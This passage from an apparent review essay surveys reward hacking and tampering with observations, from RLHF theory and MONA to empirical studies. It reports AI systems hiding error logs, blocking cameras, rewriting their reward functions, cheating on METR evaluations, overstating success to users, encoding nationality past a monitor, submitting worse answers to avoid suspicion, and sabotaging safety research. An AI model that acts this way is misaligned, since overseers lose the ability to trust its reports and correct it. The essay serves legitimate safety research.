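- *Overjustification:* the evaluator underestimates the AI's results by less, but the true value is lower, because the AI has given up something of value to make a good impression.

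The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. By the main theorem, the policy RLHF selects shows at least one of these failures if it is not truly optimal and RLHF would not select the truly optimal policy.

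A small case from the paper shows both. An AI has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then install CUDA, a package that needs them. If the CUDA installation succeeds, the total value is 11. If it fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. The AI can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the evaluator dislikes concealment. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

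Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the evaluator assigns probability 0.5 to a hidden failure when the log is silent. The evaluator then values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. In the right half of the table, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator assigns probability 0.9 to a hidden failure when the log is silent.

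| What the AI does | True value (50% success) | Apparent value | True value (10% success) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the AI to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Honest logging would look better only if the evaluator's suspicion exceeded 5/6. In the second case, the AI should stop, but a suspicious evaluator would take the silent log as evidence of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore teaches the AI to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to leave the errors visible, which is called overjustification. So making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help.

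A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs could correct for them. In a simulation with four settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The paper attributes one of these successes to luck, because the feedback did not fully determine the goal. In the setting where the correction failed, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the AI had suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices revealed only an average of the two outcomes' values. A learner could therefore overvalue success with suppressed errors, undervalue success with honest logging, and keep suppressing errors.

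When the feedback determines the goal, small errors in the beliefs attributed to the person cause only small errors in what the AI learns. Describing those beliefs at all is harder. A person doesn't have a belief about every detail of a computer's state, so the paper suggests modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them. The designer would then have to specify how the AI's model represents those features, which is the original problem again.

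Apparent value would equal true value on average if the evaluator knew the AI's exact policy, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly. Such an evaluator would know that a silent log from an error-hiding AI means a failure. The paper considers this case unrealistic, and it would be especially so during training, when the policy keeps changing.

### When an assistant has reason to hide things

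An AI with the wrong goal has an obvious reason to hide things from its evaluator. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an AI with the right goal might do so too. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a reward that only the person knows, and the assistant has to learn it from what the person does. In the partially observable version, each sees only part of the world. The reward depends on world states already specified in the game's description, so the assistant is uncertain about the person's preferences but not about which variable represents the plate.

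An action interferes with observations if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the person strictly more information. One signal is less informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the first from the second, for instance by deleting parts of it, but could not do the reverse.

When an assistant shares the person's reward, it often has good reason to show errors. In one example, an installation succeeds half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5, so the best assistant switches the log on. Emmons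 and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant never takes an interfering action.

The result changes when the assistant has information of its own. Suppose a person wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA from a list, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If it can communicate only by removing versions from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. Each removal counts as interference, because the person learns less from a shorter list on its own. But if the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the filtered list is more useful than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some games require interfering actions, but that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as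 a whole doesn't interfere.

The person's beliefs stay accurate only if the person knows enough about the assistant's policy. If they think the filtered list is complete, they will still install a compatible version, but may wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable. If the assistant could explain which versions are compatible, it wouldn't need to filter the list. Emmons and colleagues prove this for communication that uses no time or other resources, but acknowledge that real explanations take time and that people and AI systems may misunderstand each other.

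An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, a person has to choose between two computers that are both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose between ordinary and graphics processors, so it makes one of the computers appear to be built around graphics processors to learn which kind the person prefers. Many people would probably resent being shown something false, even if it led to better decisions. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the person can state the preference directly, or if the two have agreed on a way to signal it through the choice. But Emmons and colleagues argue that an assistant with many decisions to make could not reasonably ask about each one.

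Human error is another reason. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. From a short summary, the person learns only which setting is better. From the full manual, they also learn by how much. They pick the better setting with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in expected value. With the summary, d is always 4, and the person's average result is 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93. With the manual, d is 1 or 7, and the average is (0.731 + 6.994) / 2 ≈ 3.86.

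The summary therefore does slightly better, but the result depends on the model of human error. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the manual's length has no effect in the calculation. Instead, the person does worse because they are more careless when they know that little is at stake. Real people might behave differently, and the paper proposes future tests with human subjects.

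Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing between five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The person could see one number for every product, and the assistant could see the other number for some of them. The assistant could communicate only by hiding the person's number for a product, which made the person avoid it. When the assistant could see its number for two products and the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide the person's numbers for four of the five products and so make the choice itself. With a more careful person, it did better to hide fewer, because each number it hid was information that only the person had. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding anything made the result worse.

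## Can goals over observations be kept by adding sensors or limiting the agent?

A designer who can't get an agent to learn what its training observations stand for could keep a goal about observations and try to ensure that faking them doesn't increase reward. In the one-action apricot example, the photograph produced an apricot picture 99% of the time, compared with 90% for honest placing. As Turner argued, whether a reward works depends on the environment, so the designer could leave the reward alone and install better sensors or take away the tape.

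### Rewards from measured signals

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes an ambitious case for goals of this kind. David Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis. They expect future agents to learn over months or years, mostly from the results of their own actions instead of from human writing.

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anybody has seen its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They would instead use *grounded rewards*, which measure consequences. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor's might be the user's exam results. People's own reports also count, such as whether they found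 a cake tasty.

No single signal of this sort would make an agent do whatever its user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the network might return some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports are used to adjust the network through further training. The agent's goal is still about observations, which here are readings from a wristband and messages from a user.

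Silver and Sutton rely on correction for cases where the best way to raise a signal isn't the intended one. In their example, if an agent started to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

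Suppose the apricot owner eventually finds the photograph and changes the reward so that taping earns nothing. The agent goes back to placing fruit and earns 0.9 per attempt, the same as if it had never used the photograph, so the prospect of correction doesn't deter it. The owner has missed out on some apricots but removed one trick, which is a good result when only fruit is at stake. However, the photograph earns 0.09 more per attempt than placing fruit, so over 1,000 attempts the agent would gain 90 by preventing the correction.

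Steven Byrnes makes this kind of objection in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that agents will learn mainly from experience, but disputes that the proposed rewards would keep them safe. At present, when a simulated boat scores points by spinning in circles instead of racing, its programmers notice and edit the reward or the environment. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can foresee the programmers' intervention and plan around it. Such an agent might hide what it is doing until nobody can switch it off.

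Byrnes also doubts that user feedback would produce a good reward. He imagines a learning algorithm that sets weights on a hundred measured inputs, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. A very capable agent rewarded for fitness readings might force the user to exercise forever under threat of death. He argues that if every setting of the weights leads to something like this, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

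Byrnes admits that he is guessing at the details, and Silver and Sutton's network could be much less restricted than one with a hundred weights. If it received the agent's whole history, including its actions, then by Armstrong's argument some reward of this form would rank policies as the designer does. So the network may be able to express a good reward function, and Byrnes himself thinks one probably exists. But the network would have to learn it from the user's satisfaction, and a user who sees only part of what the agent does can be satisfied for the wrong reasons. Byrnes's argument also concerns agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are different because they get most of theirs from human text.

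### Can an agent find out that a signal is wrong?

In Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper's model gives each state s a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function Cₛ that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

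R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The corruption function might leave the reward unchanged in the kitchen but return 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is. The agent sees which state it is in, so the problem isn't aliasing, but it can't determine the true reward in the shower from the reward it observes there.

If any corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in every case. The proof pairs a possible world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function undoes this change before applying the original corruption. Both worlds deliver the same observed rewards, so the agent behaves identically in both. If it collects a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world, it collects 10 in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every policy's worst-case regret, meaning lost true reward, is at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example,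 the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes.

The designer therefore has to assume something about the errors. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that the designer may know some states to be safe. Even under these assumptions, they construct environments with plenty of good states where an ordinary learner loses almost all the reward it could have had. With 100 states and at most two corrupt, the worst-case loss is 0.99 per step. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. Both agents learn about the shower's reward only while they are in the shower, so no other observation can contradict the false one.

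*Decoupled feedback* changes this by letting the agent receive reports about other states. The robot could, for example, ask somebody in the kitchen what showering is worth. Suppose there are only two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the robot's feedback. An ordinary learner that observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower can't tell whether both values are right or, if one is wrong, which one. With decoupled feedback, the robot receives reports about both rooms from each room. If the reports agree, they must be true, because both rooms would have to be corrupt to give the same wrong value.

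If the reports from two rooms disagree, a report from a third would settle the matter by majority. The general theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it can get a report about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. The agent can then learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average regret per step goes to zero.

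Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations could meet this condition if the agent receives them back in the lab, where its sensors are reliable. Stories could also meet it, because an agent can hear a story about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the choices mostly reveal the value of situations the person could soon reach.

These methods take people's time, and the agent has to explore. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected every report. With ten states, three actions and up to five steps on average between any two states, the proof guarantees only that this takes fewer than about 1.2 billion steps, though the real number would probably be far lower. The agent must also visit every state at least once. That may be harmless for a bathroom robot that has to stand in the shower, but not for an agent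 that could do permanent damage.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that an error depends on where the agent is when it gets the report, not on what the report is about. A wet sensor fits this assumption, but a person who mistakes a wax apricot for fruit doesn't, because they would give the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues accept that systematic human misjudgements need different assumptions. The assumption that at most q states are corrupt may also fail as the agent becomes more capable. In the model, a room with a covered camera is a different state from the same room with a clear one, so every new way of tampering adds corrupt states.

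### Eleven cameras and an alarm

The apricot designer could add more cameras and give a reward of 1 only if all of them show an apricot. Suppose the agent can tape photographs over all the lenses in one action, and each photograph independently fails 1% of the time. With n cameras, the expected reward is 0.99ⁿ for taping up the photographs and still 0.9 for placing a real apricot. Taping is slightly better with ten cameras, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, but with eleven its expected reward falls to about 0.895 and the agent does better to place the fruit.

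If the agent made better photographs, which failed only once in a thousand times, 106 cameras would be needed. If all the pictures travel through one cable, the agent can interfere with the cable, and adding cameras doesn't help. The cameras must also be very reliable. If each one independently missed a real apricot 1% of the time, placing a real apricot would earn 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ, which is less than the fake earns with any number of cameras.

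A designer might instead add a sensor that detects tampering, such as a switch that trips when something touches the lens. Yudkowsky considered such an alarm when he set out the apricot problem. He objected that the alarm is just one more signal, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions can interfere with it too. We would therefore learn little about more capable agents from a test in which the agent could never interfere with the alarm.

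Yudkowsky did suggest using such an alarm temporarily. The designers would give the agent more actions in stages, with each stage adding a new and easier way to fake the reward. In the early stages, the alarm would identify the fake methods for the agent. The designers would then switch it off and see if the agent avoided new fakes anyway. Yudkowsky thought this was closer to something researchers could try with existing tools than an agent that identifies the cause of its observations. But the agent might learn only to avoid its own tampering. If an intruder interfered with the reward button, he would trust an agent that had learned to care about the apricot more than one trained with the alarm.

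In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski draws a broader lesson from the work on corrupted rewards. He thinks that how feedback reaches the agent matters a great deal, and that designers who try to repair a bad arrangement can end up adding patch after patch.

### Making the agent less exacting

When better feedback isn't available, a designer can stop the agent from pursuing the highest reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse one way to do this, Jessica Taylor's *quantilisation*. In its simplest form, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, and stays there. The robot would find many ways to get a high reward, so it would probably pick one other than the shower.

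Suppose at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, for example with at least half of all states worth 0.5 or more. The best threshold is then about 0.97. At least 3.2% of states pass it, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about 1 in 32. The agent gets an average true reward of at least 0.94 per step, out of a possible 1. Under similar conditions, the agents that always choose the best-looking state could miss nearly all of the available reward.

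The agent gives up some reward even when every signal is accurate, and the method works only if the high-reward actions that achieve the goal greatly outnumber those that fake it. The apricot agent has only two high-reward actions, placing the fruit and taping up the photograph. If it chose between them at random, an apricot would end up on the plate 45% of the time, which is better than never but half as often as if it always tried to place the fruit.

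### Putting the agent in a box

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter limit both what an agent can affect and how far ahead it plans. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door. The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it's too late for anything outside to raise that episode's reward. It therefore has no reason to seek power outside the room.

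The agent may still have a reason to mislead the operator, who is inside the room with it. The design also restricts what the agent can do. It could put an apricot on a plate in the room, but it can only give advice about anything outside the room. The operator has to score that advice before anybody has tried it, which is the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

The room must stay sealed for the whole episode, and the agent must also learn that events outside don't affect its reward. If it believed someone could still change its reward after the door opened, it would have a reason to influence that person. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it applies to the agent's behaviour in the long run, after it has had time to learn.

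### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit the agent's planning without a sealed room. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects to follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximise only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that the agent has an incentive to control its current state and current rewards, but not later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

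They tested MONA in a gridworld based on one that Armstrong proposed in 2015. The agent can push two blocks around a grid with a hole in one corner. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 for each block that enters the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want it to push in one block, but it can block the camera's view with one of the blocks and then get both into the hole without ending the episode early.

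A run of n steps that does the task as intended gets a total reward of 1 − 0.01n, and a run of m steps that blocks the camera gets 2 − 0.01m. Blocking the camera gives more reward unless it takes at least 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's behaviour for different planning horizons. They set the approval to each situation's value under a policy that does the task as intended. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one block. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera and collected the reward twice. Moving a block towards the camera leads to extra reward only several steps later, and MONA doesn't count later rewards.

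They then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good results without tampering. In a real task, the designers might struggle to find this horizon, because a tampering agent's measured reward would also look good. The approval in the experiment also came from a policy that already solved the task. The result supports the claim that a short horizon removes the incentive to block the camera, but it gives little evidence of how well a person could supply the approval.

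Another experiment tested what happens when approval depends on results. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model acted as a monitor and penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to signal nationality through its tone. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost none of this signalling.

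The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. But when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what a frozen decision-maker did with the rewritten application, the hidden signals returned. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks useful without checking how it turned out. This requirement conflicts with grounded rewards, which Silver and Sutton favour because such rewards measure outcomes.

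An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They propose the method for a time when people can no longer detect most reward hacking, and don't recommend it for current systems. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting even then. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that artificial general intelligence probably requires long-term goals, though he wishes it didn't.

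MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that takes only one step. In the one-action apricot example, the agent would still tape up the photograph unless the overseer's approval favoured placing by more than 0.09. If the agent had to fetch the tape, climb onto the table and cover the lens in separate steps, the overseer could withhold approval before the lens was covered. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step far too small to do unacceptable harm, but they are unsure how short the steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.

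## Do trained AI systems pursue the signal or what it was meant to measure?

Extra cameras and short planning horizons guard against an agent that looks for whatever earns the most reward. AIXI and the other ideal agents look for it by definition, but a trained neural network may not, because training only uses the reward to decide which behaviour to strengthen. A system can therefore be selected by a signal during training without aiming at that signal.

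Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a test for whether an agent pursues the signal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. The apricot agent would qualify if it taped up the photograph whenever that brought reward, and stopped placing the fruit once that no longer did.

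This test concerns only the agent's choices. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly defines an AI as having a reward-seeking motivation if it favours actions it believes will lead to high reward. Attributing this motivation to an AI helps predict what it will do, but does not imply that any part of it resembles a desire.

### What reinforcement strengthens

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, which train a neural network by making the actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations. The network often does not receive the reward as an input.

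This is why Turner thinks his trash-collecting agent may end up caring about trash. Training strengthens whatever made the agent find and carry the trash, and would strengthen thoughts about reward only if they had helped produce those actions.

It also matters what the agent already tends to do. Suppose the apricot agent has only two options, placing the fruit and taping up the photograph, with one adjustable preference for each. Under REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's essay covers, the average change in the preference for action a is proportional to

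π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses a, r(a) is the average reward for a, and r̄ is the average reward over everything the agent does. If the agent chooses each option half the time, r̄ is 0.945 and the change for taping is 0.5 × 0.045 = 0.0225. If it tapes once in a million attempts, r̄ is almost exactly 0.9 and the change is about 0.00000009, which is 250,000 times smaller. An ideal planner would tape up the photograph in both cases, but the trained agent that hardly ever tapes might go on placing fruit for as long as anybody uses it.

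Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible one will leave some highly rewarded actions untried.

Turner argues that training which favours networks that get a lot of reward need not produce networks that aim at reward. He notes that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. He also points out that reward usually coincides with other things. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

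This reply seems right, but it offers the designer little reassurance, because it implies that selection doesn't favour wanting apricots over wanting reward either. Selection also stops being neutral between the two once the scorer makes mistakes. If the agent sometimes tapes up the photograph during training and earns more reward for it, training favours taping up the photograph.

Turner later limited the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient training, in which the agent doesn't plan with an explicit model. An agent built to search for plans with high predicted reward does aim at reward.

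Language models are a harder case for Turner's argument. They are trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen a thought like "the grader probably wants this" from the start. Turner had not analysed this case when he wrote the essay, and it has since made him less sceptical about reward-seeking.

He conceded in the essay that a varied set of tasks might matter. Practice at mazes and practice at sonnets strengthen different skills, but both could strengthen thinking about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives this as a main reason to expect reward-seeking, since working out what the grader will reward is a good strategy under almost any reward function.

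### Telling the possibilities apart

A coding model that makes its tests pass without writing a working program may be seeking the grader's approval, trying to pass the task's checks, or repeating a trick that training happened to reinforce. Each explanation predicts different behaviour in other situations.

| What the model has learned | If it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else | If nobody grades the work |
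|---|---|---|
| To seek the grader's approval | It does what the grader now rewards | Hard to predict |
| To pass the task as checked | It still tries to make the tests pass | It tries to pass whatever tests there are |
| A habit | It repeats the habit | It repeats the habit |
| To do what people intended | It does the intended task | It does the intended task |

A real model could be a mixture of these, and could differ from one kind of task to another.

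Some trained systems fairly clearly pursue neither the reward signal nor what it was meant to measure. In a well-known experiment that Højmark and colleagues cite, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, running to the right gets the agent neither the coin nor the reward.

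*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a stranger case. OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that scores outputs, to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then began mentioning goblins excessively, partly because OpenAI used outputs from the trained models to train new ones. A learned habit is enough to explain this, since the behavior didn't require any model to represent the fact that mentioning goblins raised scores.

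### Early experiments

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues built a small simulated garden where an agent got reward for tomatoes that looked watered. The agent could make every tomato look watered by stepping onto a bucket. Standard learning algorithms learned to do this instead of watering the tomatoes.

In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues reported that a simulated robot hand trained on people's judgements of video clips learned to fool its evaluators. According to Rogero, the hand hovered in front of the ball it was supposed to grab.

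In both experiments, training selected behaviour using a faulty signal. The results give little evidence about what the agents aimed at, because a network that had only learned to go to the bucket, or to put the hand in a certain place, would behave the same way.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, came closer to Turner's test. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of cheating. They then gave it a task where it could rewrite its own reward function, which it had never done in training. It rewrote the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

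The result shows that practice at milder cheating can lead to reward tampering without direct training in it. But the model nearly always left its reward function alone. A reward optimizer in Turner's sense would have tampered reliably, though it might have held back if it expected somebody to notice.

### When instructions don't stop the cheating

By 2025, the cheating was happening in leading commercial models that nobody had trained to cheat on purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, reported in June 2025 how often a model reward hacked on one task, meaning that it scored well by a method the task's designers didn't intend. Rogero reproduces the results for different versions of the instructions:

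| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows may not mean much, but no version of the request came close to stopping the behaviour. This counts against the charitable explanation that the model wanted to do what people intended and guessed wrong about which methods they would accept. That explanation could still hold if the model didn't regard its method as cheating. We can't tell from these results whether the model acted out of habit or aimed to pass the check, because it might ignore the request in either case.

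A model's written reasoning also gives some evidence of what it is pursuing. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman thinks this suggests that models often see exploits as legitimate problem-solving, which is consistent with a model trying to pass the task as checked. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such reasoning often doesn't clearly correspond to the model's final actions, and that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

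Models also behave this way outside tests. The research group Transluce found that in real coding sessions with users, models often overstated their success and made their work harder to check. Nearly 2% of the sessions were severe cases, according to Rogero's summary. No training algorithm was rewarding the models during these sessions. A learned habit would explain the behaviour, and so would an aim to satisfy whoever checks the work, which here is the user.

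### How much can a score overstate?

METR (2026) found that cheating could make its measurements of a model's 50% time horizon almost meaningless. This horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted a model as cheating if it improved its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task ruled out.

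| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives such a wide interval because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

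The evaluators were in the same position as the apricot owner, since the score is also just an observation. They could correct only for the cheating they detected, so any cheating they missed would make even the lowest estimate too high.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in different ways on different tasks, and METR saw it reason about the evaluation environment. This is some evidence that the cheating wasn't a simple habit, which wouldn't adapt in this way. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't measure only the model's own tendencies.

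During a security evaluation, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood Research reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's automated scorer, not to find the answers.

In another case, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, a model had obtained answers it wasn't supposed to see. Højmark and colleagues recount that it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was considering what a person would think of its score, whereas a model that had only learned to copy answers, or that pursued only the score, would have submitted the perfect solution.

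### Does rewarding cheating change anything else?

Rewarding a model for a trick that passes tests can change how it behaves elsewhere, which suggests that it learns more than the trick. In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, learning to reward hack drastically increased the rates of deception, of disrupting monitors and of sabotaging safety research, according to Rogero's summary. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

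A remedy called inoculation prompting was more successful. The trainers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model can still cheat and get rewarded for it, but it now has permission. Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

Both results are hard to explain if training strengthens only a particular sequence of actions. Permission changes what the model learns from being rewarded, even though the trick and the reward stay the same. The model seems to learn something about the kind of act it is performing, such as "I do things I am not supposed to do". This differs from wanting reward, and sabotaging safety research wouldn't obviously earn any. It is closer to Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever led to the action, but here reward strengthened something much broader and worse than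 an interest in passing tests.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish models that follow the grader from models that follow people. Both behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers changed what each model believed about the grader.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that treated the new belief as true. Putting the belief in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. Some documents described a grader that gives higher scores to programs with single quotation marks. The documents described only what the grader or other parties prefer, never an AI acting on those preferences, so that the models couldn't simply imitate what they had read.

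Changing one belief at a time gave misleading results. In an early trial, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. A model might similarly follow the grader's taste because it assumes users share that taste.

The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used f:

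gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when users prefer it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. If the model were writing out of habit, the gap would be near zero, because its style would be the same either way.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gap always correctly indicated which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

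They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, and gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on two of the four main sets of tasks, while the evidence on the other two was mixed.

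The same method worked on honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the job. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
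|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is the best evidence so far that a training run can produce a model that follows its grader. The late model usually gave up on the task when it believed the grader gave more weight to honesty, even though it had also read that the leadership preferred a finished task. A habit of breaking promises would have led it to break them about equally often in both cases. If it had aimed only to pass the task as checked, it would have used the tool in both, since it couldn't finish otherwise. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

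Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat when it trained them on coding tasks. Compared with the original models, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that learning to cheat had made them more sensitive to graders in general.

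The evidence is limited because the o3 results come from a single training run, most of the tasks were short programming problems, and the checkpoints were not a released product. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. A small gap in another model could therefore mean either that the model doesn't follow its grader or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

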